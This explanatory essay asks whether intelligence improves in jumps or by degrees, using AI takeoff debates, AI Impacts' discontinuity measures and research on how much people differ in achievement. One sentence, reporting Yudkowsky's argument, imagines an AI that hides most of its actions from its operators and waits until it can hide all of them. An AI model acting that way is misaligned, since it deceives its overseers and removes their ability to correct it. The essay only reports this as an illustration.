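# Does intelligence improve in jumps or by degrees? The gap between individual humans as a test case

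## What does it mean for gains in intelligence to come in jumps?

Whether intelligence improves by degrees or in jumps is an open question in forecasting artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the evidence comes from humans and other animals. Two people whose brains have the same design and nearly the same size can differ enormously in what they achieve. One might work out a new theory in physics that the other could not work out in a lifetime. Humans and chimpanzees present the same puzzle on a larger scale, since they are closely related but only humans build power stations.

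Some forecasters draw a lesson for machines from this. Their argument appears in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a survey by a research group that studies past technology to forecast AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Brain size varies modestly among people and appears to correlate with intelligence, and people who differ in intelligence seem to differ greatly in some important skills, such as theorising about physics. If the small difference in brains causes the large difference in results, then a modest addition of computing hardware might improve a machine's results by a similarly large amount. AI Impacts currently finds this argument weak. Understanding why someone might doubt it requires separating the steps between the difference in brains and the difference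 in results.

### From brain to result

An *input* is anything that changes to make a mind better, such as genes, brain size, computing power, training data, algorithms or research effort. Inputs affect *capability*, which is how well the mind performs on specified tasks. Capability in turn affects *effectiveness*, which is the results the mind achieves in the world, such as discoveries, income, victories or output. One curve relates input to capability, and another relates capability to effectiveness. Neither curve shows how quickly each quantity grows from year to year, which is a third relation. People who argue about "sudden" progress often confuse the three.

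An invented example illustrates the distinction. A firm sells a program that answers engineering questions. Every year the firm adds the same amount of computing power, and the program solves five more problems on a fixed test of 100 than it did the year before. Two small customers sign up each year. Another 28 large customers all buy whichever program is best, and the best rival program solves 52 problems.

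| Year | Input: computing power (units) | Capability: problems solved out of 100 | Effectiveness: contracts held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 6 |
| 4 | 40 | 55 | 36 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 38 |
| 6 | 60 | 65 | 40 |

Computing power and test scores rise in straight lines. Contracts jump in year 4, when the program passes its rival and the large customers switch to it at the same time. The program learns to solve five more problems that year, but someone who sees only the contracts might think it has become six times as clever.

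A jump can also occur earlier in the chain without producing a jump at the end. In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), two researchers who have long disagreed about how AI will develop, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day. This is a large gain in capability, but patients get the vaccine hardly any sooner, because design is no longer the slow part of getting it to them.

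Paul Christiano's basic argument, which Yudkowsky goes through line by line in that exchange, has two premises. The first is about how capability changes over time: before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one. The second is about how effectiveness changes with capability: the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as its successor could. Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second.

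Yudkowsky more or less does that. He grants that one can always find a precursor of some kind, but denies that it must have had a proportionate effect. A system built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to wait, and to act once it can hide all of them. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the human impact on the environment. These cases establish that the second premise can fail, but not how often it does. The 95% figure for chimpanzees is only illustrative, since nobody has measured "brain tech".

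If capability rises steeply with hardware, as the comparison between human brains might suggest, developers would have every reason to buy a lot of hardware early, and their gains would be spread over many years. AI Impacts argues that the steepness would produce a sudden jump only if the opportunity to add hardware itself opened suddenly.

### Measuring a jump

From here on, a *discontinuity* means a single step far above the previous trend. Its size is the number of years that much progress would have taken at the old rate. This measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases from bridges to explosives, and it makes very different technologies comparable.

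In the table, contracts rise by 2 a year and then gain 30 in one step, so the jump is worth about 15 years of progress, or strictly 14 after subtracting the year between the two readings. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a larger example, in which a metric that has been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The 200 new units are worth 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. It calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a longer one "large". Because of the subtraction, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in one day shows no discontinuity.

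The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on what the old trend was, and deciding that is harder than doing the arithmetic. Contracts in the first three years went 2, 4, 6, which looks linear, but the number also tripled in two years, which could be read as exponential growth. At that exponential rate, the climb from 6 to 36 would take a little over three years, so the same step would be a discontinuity of about two years instead of 14. By convention, AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else, treats a series that does not curve upward as linear, and starts a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. A researcher then judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to mean much. The researchers call the jumps that pass this check "robust", and they are open about the fact that this is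 a judgement.

### Fast and discontinuous are different properties

Progress is fast when its curve is steep, and discontinuous when it departs from its previous curve. Writers use *slow*, *gradual*, *fast* and *discontinuous* to mean entirely different things, as *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* points out, and this causes a good deal of apparent disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares progress that is continuous but fast to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away, but one still would not want to ski down it. The article discusses a model by Tom Davidson that requires no jumps, even though AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

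The clearest case of smooth but ever faster growth is a hyperbolic curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date. Take the formula *x* = 100 / (100 − *t*), with *t* in years. The value is 1 at the start, 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75, 8 at year 87.5 and 16 at year 93.75. An analyst at year 75 who assumes exponential growth has seen two doublings in 75 years and expects the next two to take another 75. They take less than 19, so the analyst will regard them as a discontinuity of about 56 years, although the curve has no break.

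In real data too, whether growth counts as a jump can depend on the trend one expects. If one expects linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts finds eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of the largest class of British warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. If one expects hyperbolic growth, it finds none. The same change moves the SS *Great Eastern*, a gigantic passenger steamer of the 1850s, from about 400 years ahead of the trend to 11 or 13.

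This does not make the hyperbola the right choice. A flexible enough curve, chosen afterwards, can fit any jump, so it matters whether an observer had reason to choose it beforehand. The ship hyperbola also could not have continued, because it predicted ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), it seems to have taken about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. The question arises most clearly with a self-improving AI. If each improvement makes the next one slightly quicker, there is no discontinuity on the definition used here, though AI Impacts concedes that the result could look much like one to people living through it.

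Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the time scale. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky says there was a reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction one hour before the first one did so in Chicago. Readings taken every minute would have shown a gradual approach, while a decade-by-decade history of energy shows a break. Similarly, about seven million years of intermediate forms lie between chimpanzees and humans, which is ample time for gradual change by most standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares those seven million years with some 500 million years of animal evolution, scales the whole period down to the length of AI research since 1955, and gets a transition of about one year. The article calls this comparison forced, but it shows that we can't say whether a change was sudden without specifying a metric, an earlier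 trend and a unit of time. For anyone who has to respond to the change, the sensible unit is the time a response takes.

### Steps, slopes and gains that happen once

The trend after a surprise matters as much as the surprise's size. A *level jump* raises a trend line once and leaves its later slope unchanged, while a *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress. If a metric that grows by 2 a year gets a level jump of 30, it will have gained 50 after ten years and 70 after twenty. If its growth instead rises from 2 to 5 a year, with no level jump, it will also have gained 50 after ten years, but 100 after twenty.

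Book production in Western Europe looks like a change in slope. AI Impacts estimates that its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of the printing press. Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, had both a jump and a change in slope. In 1987, a new compound raised the record temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

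A *one-time gain* comes from crossing a threshold or using up an opportunity, so more of the same effort cannot repeat it. A threshold is a point at which a small increase in one quantity produces a disproportionate change in another. Unlike the first two terms, which describe the shape of a line, this one describes the cause of that shape. The invented firm overtook its rival once. Its program still solves five more problems every year, but that now brings in two customers a year, as it did before the firm overtook its rival.

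It can be hard to infer the cause of a jump from its shape while the jump is happening. Egypt's pyramids raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, through five successive record-holders. Grace notes that nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. But an Egyptian with good historical data who watched the third or fourth of these pyramids go up could reasonably have inferred that heights would keep growing at the new rate.

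The gap between an ordinary and an exceptional human mind leaves it unclear whether a further improvement of the same size would bring a similar gain. It should if ability keeps rising steadily with each improvement. But if the gap exists because exceptional people have crossed a threshold, the next improvement might bring very little.

### Where the question came from

The argument took its modern form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a gifted team on that plan for years. The team amazed its profession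 in 1968 but lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, not just a few key ideas. Yudkowsky replied that human brains, unlike Engelbart's team, did take over, and he attributed the difference to how strongly each gain fed into the next.

Arguments from analogies like these can go on indefinitely. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side formalize its curves of return on investment, so that it could state which accounts history had already refuted. Katja Grace of AI Impacts instead studied the historical record. She began *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015) with nuclear weapons, which delivered about 6,000 years of progress in explosive power per weight in one step, and asked how unusual such cases are.

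Christiano (2018) then restated the gradual position in *Takeoff speeds* and added an economic criterion. "Takeoff" is the field's word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

On the gradual view, capability and effectiveness will grow continuously, though perhaps very steeply, because slightly worse versions of any powerful system come first and already have much of its effect. On the discontinuous view, a small addition to the input will at some point produce a mind far more general than any before it, with effects no one would have expected from earlier trends.

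## How much do individual humans differ in what they achieve?

The argument from human brains to sudden machine progress assumes that people with similar brains achieve vastly different things. We can't tell how large that difference is from intelligence quotient (IQ) scores, even though they are the obvious way to measure it.

### Why IQ does not measure the size of the gap

The designers of an IQ test give it to a large sample of people, rank them by performance, and assign scores that form a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how far people typically fall from the average. A score of 140 therefore means that someone did better than about 996 people in every 1,000, and a score of 70 means better than about 23. The ratio between the two scores is meaningless because it depends on the average the designers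 chose. If they had chosen 0 instead of 100, the same two people would have scored 40 and −30.

Differences between IQ scores are not much safer to interpret than ratios. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test's designers spaced the ranks that way. People would rank in the same order whether the speed at which they solve hard problems doubled with every 15 points or rose by only 5%, so their IQ scores and the bell curve would also be the same.

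AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes IQ as one of several measures of cognitive performance, and notes that no general measure is meaningful across all possible minds. It describes the difficulty of building a machine that performs at each level as a preferable measure of distance, but gives no formal unit for this either.

That leaves output, the countable things people produce. Output measures effectiveness, not capability, so it also reflects a person's employer, market and luck. Much of the research on human differences consists of attempts to remove these influences.

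### Ordinary jobs

The gap is easiest to measure where many people do nearly the same task. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, compared the spread of output in jobs that demand different amounts of information processing. They adjusted for measurement error, which exaggerates the differences between workers because some are measured in an unusually bad week, and for range restriction, which understates the differences because employers have already turned away many of the weakest applicants. After both adjustments, the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs, and it was considerably larger in sales.

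If output follows a bell curve, these figures imply modest gaps. A mail carrier at the 99th percentile does about 1.4 times as much work as the median carrier. For cooks, the ratio is about 1.7. Output in high-complexity jobs such as law and medicine did not follow a bell curve, so we can't tell from the 48% figure how far ahead the best lawyers are.

A wide-ranging review from 2021 gives a larger spread for ordinary jobs. *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Daniel and Todd, reports that the top 1% of workers in low- and medium-complexity jobs produce 3 to 3.7% of the total. This appears to be twice the correct figure. On a bell curve, the top 1% lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 19% of average output, they produce 1 + 2.67 × 0.19 ≈ 1.5 times the average, and therefore 1.5% of the total. If it is 32%, they produce about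 1.9%. The error affects the review's conclusion that cooks are not very different from scientists, because the most prolific 1% of scientists write 4% of the papers, which is about twice the corrected share for cooks.

It is also unclear how much of the spread in performance in ordinary jobs comes from intelligence. Daniel and Todd cite two large analyses that estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance, one at 0.51 and the other at 0.22. The two groups corrected differently for measurement error and range restriction. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation in performance that general mental ability accounts for, which is 26% on the first estimate and 5% on the second.

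### Science, entertainment and sport

Scientific publication is far more unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted chemists' and physicists' publications and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 would have two, 11 would have three and one would have ten. This relation, now called Lotka's law, is a power law, one type of heavy-tailed distribution, where a few very large cases make up much of the total.

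O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that human performance in general follows a power law. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and tested whether a bell curve or a power law fitted each sample better. The largest of their five studies counted the articles that 490,185 researchers published in the top five journals of their fields between 2000 and mid-2009. The power law fitted better in all 54 fields. Under a bell curve, about 35 authors in agriculture would have published ten or more articles, but 460 did. Similarly, five of the 3,313 people nominated for a Grammy award would have had more than ten nominations, but 64 did. The results for politicians were less uniform, and the power law fitted better in 31 of 42 samples.

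Fitting the data better than a bell curve was not a demanding test, however. The agricultural researchers averaged 1.91 articles with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a bell curve with those values would assign more than a fifth of them a negative number of articles. The sample also excludes everyone who tried to publish in a leading journal and failed.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, attributed the extreme results to the choice of measures. They set out seven conditions that a measure should meet, including that it cover the full range of performers, apply to a fixed period and compare people in comparable jobs. They examined data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations. When a measure failed one or more conditions, a highly skewed curve sometimes fitted best. Measures that came closer to meeting all seven gave a bell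 curve.

Basketball illustrates the disagreement. O'Boyle and Aguinis used the career points of 3,932 professional players, while Beck and colleagues used points per minute played, which are not heavy-tailed. A player's career total is his scoring rate multiplied by his playing time, which depends on how many minutes his coach gives him and how many seasons his club keeps him. Better scorers tend to get more of both, so a moderate difference in rate can become a large difference in total.

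The seven conditions themselves make a bell curve more likely, because one of them requires a measure to add up many separate behaviours, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve almost regardless of what the quantities are. Career totals are also a reasonable way to measure what a person contributes over a lifetime. Points per minute are closer to capability and career points are closer to effectiveness, so both sides can be right about what they measured. The per-minute figure is more relevant to the argument about brains.

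### Programmers

Claims about huge gaps between individuals are especially common in software. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, McConnell calls a tenfold difference between programmers with the same experience one of the field's most replicated results. Daniel and Todd mention a Google executive who reportedly put the difference at 300-fold, though he meant the value of the work, not its quantity.

William Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University tested the idea in 2019 by comparing programmers with themselves as well as with one another. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) reports that only half the variation in the effort a program took came from differences between programmers, while the rest came from the same programmer doing better on some days than on others. Few people were at the extremes, and it was seldom the same person who did best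 or worst. Most of the differences came from a few very poor performances rather than from exceptionally good ones.

A rough calculation shows how much day-to-day variation shrinks the famous tenfold ratio. Suppose the fastest programmer in a group finishes a task in a tenth of the time the slowest one takes. If half the variance comes from day-to-day variation, the lasting spread between programmers is √0.5, or about 0.71, of the observed spread. On a scale of ratios, tenfold then becomes 10^0.71, or about fivefold. (The calculation assumes that ratios of effort follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true because Nichols's data include a few very poor performances.) Fivefold is still a large difference between the slowest and the fastest, but the difference between the middle and the fastest would be a little over twofold, and probably less, because the poor performances account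 for most of the spread.

Nichols measured effort, so his result provides little evidence about whether some programmers can design systems that others could not design at all. But it undermines the common practice of timing each person once and treating the whole range of times as a difference in skill.

### Why rewards and recognition exaggerate the gap

The largest recorded gaps come from markets. Among companies funded by Y Combinator, an investor in young technology firms, the top 1% account for more than four-fifths of their total value, according to Daniel and Todd. Among novelists who spent at least six weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, a writer at the 99th percentile stayed on it 26 times as long as the median writer.

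This doesn't show that the first novelist writes 26 times as well, because the size of a reward reveals very little about the size of the difference in quality. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a small difference in quality can lead to a large difference in reward. Customers prefer the better of two performers even when the difference is small, and technology lets one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's article borrows Rosen's example of economics textbooks, where almost nobody buys the tenth-best even though it may be nearly as good as the best. But a landscape gardener can only be in one garden at a time, so the tenth-best gardener still has plenty of customers.

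Being popular can also make something more popular, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated this in 2006 with a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands to more than 14,000 people. Some visitors chose songs without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The rest were split into eight groups, or "worlds", and could see how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

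Seeing other people's choices widened the gap between successful and unsuccessful songs. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs became popular in different worlds. One song ranked 26th among the independent visitors, first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most songs were in between, and a chart from a single world would have been a poor guide to which of these people liked. Real careers resemble a single world, since nobody can rerun them to see who else might have become famous.

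Scientists face a similar problem, because researchers often cite papers that are already widely cited. Credit for joint work adds to the problem, because O'Boyle and Aguinis counted each article in full for every author. The head of a large laboratory could therefore collect a long list of publications that other people mostly wrote. Another commenter on Daniel and Todd's article points out that the best scientist in a field might get 1,000 more citations than a slightly weaker one, but a funder shouldn't necessarily pay that much more for the best scientist's work.

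Institutions also matter. A person at the 90th percentile of income earned about 4.5 times the median worldwide in 2005, but only 1.6 times the median within Sweden. The world figure is higher largely because wages differ greatly between countries, which has little to do with differences between brains.

### Separating luck from lasting differences in science

A lottery produces enormous differences in wealth between people who all had the same chance of winning, as 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) points out. Past achievement can therefore be unequal even when ability is not. To tell luck from ability, researchers need to observe the same people many times.

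This is possible in science because scientists publish many papers. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues built a model that Daniel and Todd examine in detail. The model treats a paper's citation count as a product, *Q* × *p*. The factor *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. The factor *p* is luck, which the model draws afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Sinatra and colleagues fitted the model to 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least twenty years. The table gives the results as multiples of the median.

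| Quantity | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Luck of a single paper (*p*) | 9.4 | 36 |
| The scientist's own factor (*Q*) | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Papers written over a career | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Citations over a career | 7.5 | 25 |

Luck matters more than *Q* to how well any one paper does. The fitted distributions imply that the standard deviation of *p* is about 1.2 times its mean, while that of *Q* is about half its mean. But a typical career in this sample contains about 28 papers, and averaging over 28 independent draws of *p* reduces the variation from luck to less than a quarter of the mean. Lasting differences between scientists therefore outweigh luck over a whole career. Sinatra and colleagues also tested a simpler model in which all scientists had the same *Q*, and rejected it because it did not fit the data.

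The results also suggest that fame alone doesn't explain the differences in citations between scientists. Any paper in a scientist's career is as likely as any other to be the most cited, whereas later papers would tend to be the most cited if each success brought more attention to the next paper. *Q* may still reflect more than ability, since a prestigious department or a fashionable subject could raise a scientist's citations from the first paper to the last.

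*Q* is a useful but limited predictor. An estimate of *Q* from early in a career identifies future Nobel prize winners better than total citations do, while the number of papers alone does barely better than chance. Yet among scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, forecasts based on their first 20 papers were badly wrong for about 40%.

### Does measured ability still matter at the top?

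A test taken in childhood is a better check than citations on whether ability itself matters, because citations come after a scientist has a job, colleagues and a reputation. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, gave the SAT, an American university entrance test, to gifted children of about 12 or 13. Nearly all such children get nearly everything right on tests meant for their age, so those tests barely distinguish between them.

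Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2005) spent about twenty years following 1,975 people who had scored in the top 1% for their age. They divided the participants into quarters by their early mathematics scores. The highest quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest, and more often held permanent posts at leading universities. Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found that, at each level of degree, people with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

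These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that extra ability stops mattering above some fairly high level. They don't show that ability alone caused the differences in achievement, because a child with an extraordinary score may also attract better teachers and more encouragement. The studies also mostly record whether people reached a milestone, such as a first patent, so they provide little evidence of how much more the most able people achieved.

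Daniel and Todd cite Agarwal and Gaulé (2018), who found that each additional point scored in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations in later life. If those percentages compound, a contestant who scores 20 points more than another, out of a possible 42, can expect about 1.7 times the publications and 2.4 times the citations. Even among some of the world's most talented young mathematicians, differences in score are associated with differences in later output, though these are a few-fold rather than a hundredfold.

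A large Swedish study seems to point the other way. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared 59,000 men's wages with their scores on a compulsory test for military service. Ability and wages rose together across most of the range, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Ability also levelled off among men in prestigious occupations, though less clearly.

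The American researchers began with able children and asked what they achieved, whereas Keuschnigg and colleagues began with successful men and asked how able they were. Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose everyone's income rises steadily with ability, but a few people, chosen at random, also receive a windfall of several million euros. The very richest will nearly all be windfall winners, and their average ability will be ordinary, yet each additional point of ability will still raise everyone's expected income by the same amount. So the Swedish plateau is what one would expect if something with a heavier tail than ability, such as luck or family connections, determines who gets the very highest wages, and it does not show that ability stops being useful.

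The plateau may also be less general than it looks. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills, so it can't show whether top earners stand out in other abilities. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* instead reports that the relationship gets steeper near the top, whether the analysis starts from ability or from earnings. Until someone explains why the two results differ, the Swedish study is weak evidence about ability at the top, but it is still a good reason not to treat a very high income as proof of exceptional intelligence.

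### How much of the gap survives

The corrections change little for routine work, because Hunter and colleagues had already adjusted for measurement error and the gaps were small. In such work, an excellent worker does perhaps one and a half times as much as an ordinary one. The gap is wider in complex professions. Among programmers, the fastest seem to be a few times as fast as the slowest, a difference that seems real and lasting.

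The best evidence for large, persistent differences comes from science. A physicist at the 99th percentile of *Q* earns about three times as many citations per paper as the median physicist, without adjusting for advantages that last a whole career. Scientists also differ in how many papers they write, and their total citations are the number of papers multiplied by the citations per paper. Someone at the 99th percentile of both *Q* and output would collect about eleven times the median number of citations. Such people are very rare, because the two factors are only weakly related.

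The results of bestselling novels and technology companies don't show how many times more able one person is than another, but some of the success is predictable. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's article cites a Canadian programme that rated inventions before they reached the market. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. Daniel and Todd's best guess is that large, partly predictable differences are widespread in complex work whose results can reach many people. They call this debatable and say the review made them a little less confident of it.

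The threefold gap understates how much people in general differ, because all the physicists in Sinatra's sample were successful professionals who had already spent twenty years in physics. Most people would never publish a paper in a physics journal, so the ratio of a physicist's output to theirs would involve dividing by zero. The same difficulty arises among professionals when only one person solves a problem. Counting solutions gives one for that person and zero for the rest, whether the solver was much more able than the others or only slightly.

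## Do large gaps between people come from a threshold or from many small differences?

When only one person can solve a problem, that person's brain may have some feature that all the others lack. Or it may have the same features, each working a little better, and the combined advantage may be just enough to solve the problem. Genetics offers one way to check, because a single decisive feature would probably show up as a few genes with large effects.

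### Many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect

Researchers look for such genes with genome-wide association studies. They collect DNA from people who have taken a cognitive test and read several hundred thousand positions where people often differ by a single letter. Everyone inherits two copies of each position, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of a given letter. For each position, the researchers check whether average scores rise or fall with the number of copies. With so many positions to test, the usual standards of significance would produce tens of thousands of false positives. Researchers therefore usually accept an association only if chance would produce one that strong less than once in 20 million tests. Small effects reach that standard only in very large samples.

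For years, samples were too small to detect genetic associations with intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes a 2011 study of more than 3,000 people that found no associated positions. In 2018, three studies with overlapping samples of about 250,000 to 300,000 people each found between 148 and 205 associated regions. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* reports 550 associations in a sample of more than 455,000 people. About 185,000 of them had no test score, so the researchers estimated one from other data, and some of the associations probably reflect things other than cognition.

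The effects of individual genetic variants are tiny. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 34 traits and found that each common variant associated with a trait accounted, on average, for 0.023% of the variation between people. For a trait measured on the IQ scale, that would be about a third of a point per copy if the variant's two forms were equally common.

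An invented example shows how many small genetic effects can separate people. Suppose ability depended only on 10,000 equally strong variants, each with a helpful and an unhelpful form that were equally common. Everyone would have two copies of each variant, and about 10,000 of those 20,000 copies would be helpful, with a standard deviation of 71. Someone four standard deviations above average, about one person in 30,000, would have some 10,280 helpful copies. That is 51.4% instead of 50%, and there is no threshold between the two. Ability far above that of the ablest person alive would also be possible, although nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up that far outside the human range.

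### What genetic studies miss

The genetic variants identified so far explain only a small part of the differences in test scores. Adding up a person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects, gives a *polygenic score*. According to Deary and colleagues, such scores predicted 4 to 7% of the variation in intelligence in new samples, and 10.6% in one study. Heritability, the share of the variation in a population associated with genetic differences, is much higher. Twin and family studies estimate it at about 50% across all ages and at 70% or slightly more in some samples of adults. A few decisive genes could in principle account for some of the heritability that the identified variants don't explain.

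Wainschtein and colleagues used whole-genome sequences from 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers, and included variants as rare as one copy in 10,000. Together, these variants accounted for 33% of the variation in scores on a short reasoning test. An estimate based on relatives in the same database was 41%, but the difference could be due to chance. The 33% includes only the variants' separate effects, added together, so most of the inherited variation in scores on this test doesn't seem to require special combinations of genes.

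Sequencing still misses rarer variants, many long rearrangements of DNA, and the 8% or so of the genome that is absent from the reference map the researchers used. Some of what it does detect is an effect of the parents' genes, which help shape the home a child grows up in. Studies of unrelated people mix this effect with that of the child's own genes, as *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* explains. In one study of education that Deary and colleagues cite, removing the parental effects reduced the genetic share of the variation from 29% to 17%, though with wide uncertainty.

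A more serious limitation for questions about genius is that association studies measure average effects in samples of mostly ordinary people. If one person in ten million had a combination of genes that produced a different kind of mind, the averages would not reveal it. The genetic evidence makes a threshold unlikely within the ordinary range, but we can learn little from it about the most extreme minds.

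### Brain size explains little

In 2013, Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and IQ at around 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Larger samples give a slightly lower figure. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with over 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis under many different assumptions, most reasonable choices gave results in the mid-0.20s. Early studies found higher correlations, including 0.51 in the first report based on brain scans of healthy men, and researchers seem to have published strong results more readily than weak ones. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, found a correlation of 0.28 in a single sample of 18,426 people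 aged 44 to 81. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites another large study that found only 0.19 for reasoning ability.

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in test scores. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly a tenth larger, score 3.6 IQ points higher on average. Even this may overstate the effect of size because, as Yudkowsky notes, good childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could increase both brain size and test scores. Men have considerably larger brains than women on average, yet Deary and colleagues report little or no difference in average intelligence.

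Yudkowsky's example of an extreme mind is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose scientific productivity was far more than twice the average. Yudkowsky observes that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice as large as average. That is a loose upper limit, and the correlation between brain size and intelligence suggests a much smaller difference. People four standard deviations above average in intelligence would typically have brains only about one standard deviation larger than average. Yudkowsky concludes that something other than size must account for most of von Neumann's advantage. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to think that adding a modest amount of hardware would greatly improve a machine, though small changes in design might still matter a great deal.

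### Do ordinary people have faulty copies of the same design?

One possible difference in design is *mutation load*, the number of slightly harmful mutations that a person carries. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes the harmful ones only slowly. A harmful variant settles at a frequency of roughly the mutation rate divided by the fraction by which each copy reduces a person's expected number of surviving children. Suppose mutations damage one copy in 100,000 of a particular gene each generation, and each damaged copy reduces the expected number of surviving children by 1%. About one copy in 1,000 will then be damaged. If 5,000 such genes mattered to the brain, the average person would have ten damaged copies, and most people would have between four and sixteen. An exceptional mind would have the standard human design with unusually few faults.

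Rare variants are the most likely place to find this kind of damage because selection keeps harmful variants rare, as the blog post *Is missing heritability actually missing?* explains. Wainschtein and colleagues found that rare variants accounted for about 43% of the heritability of educational attainment that their sequences captured. The study that found 550 common-variant associations also identified 26 genes in which rare variants were associated with reasoning scores. Earlier research had linked 18 of these genes to intelligence or to conditions that affect the developing brain.

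Further evidence comes from people at the extremes. Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, studied 74 traits, from blood measurements to cognitive tests. They used common variants to calculate polygenic scores for people in the top and bottom 1% for each trait. In most traits, at least one of these groups had less extreme scores than expected, so other factors must have contributed to their extreme values. Rare variants with large effects explained part of the shortfall. For traits where people with higher values tend to have more children, the shortfall was about four times as large in the bottom group as in the top one. We would expect this if rare mutations are mostly harmful, but it is an average across many traits and may not hold for intelligence.

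Mutation load is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. On average across Wainschtein's 34 traits, common variants accounted for 68% of the heritability estimated from relatives, and rare variants for only 20%. Selection would have kept a seriously harmful variant rare. Trade-offs may also keep some variants in circulation. Deary and colleagues report that variants associated with higher test scores tend to go with better health and longer life, which fits mutation load. But these variants also tend to go with slightly higher rates of autism and anorexia, which fits trade-offs.

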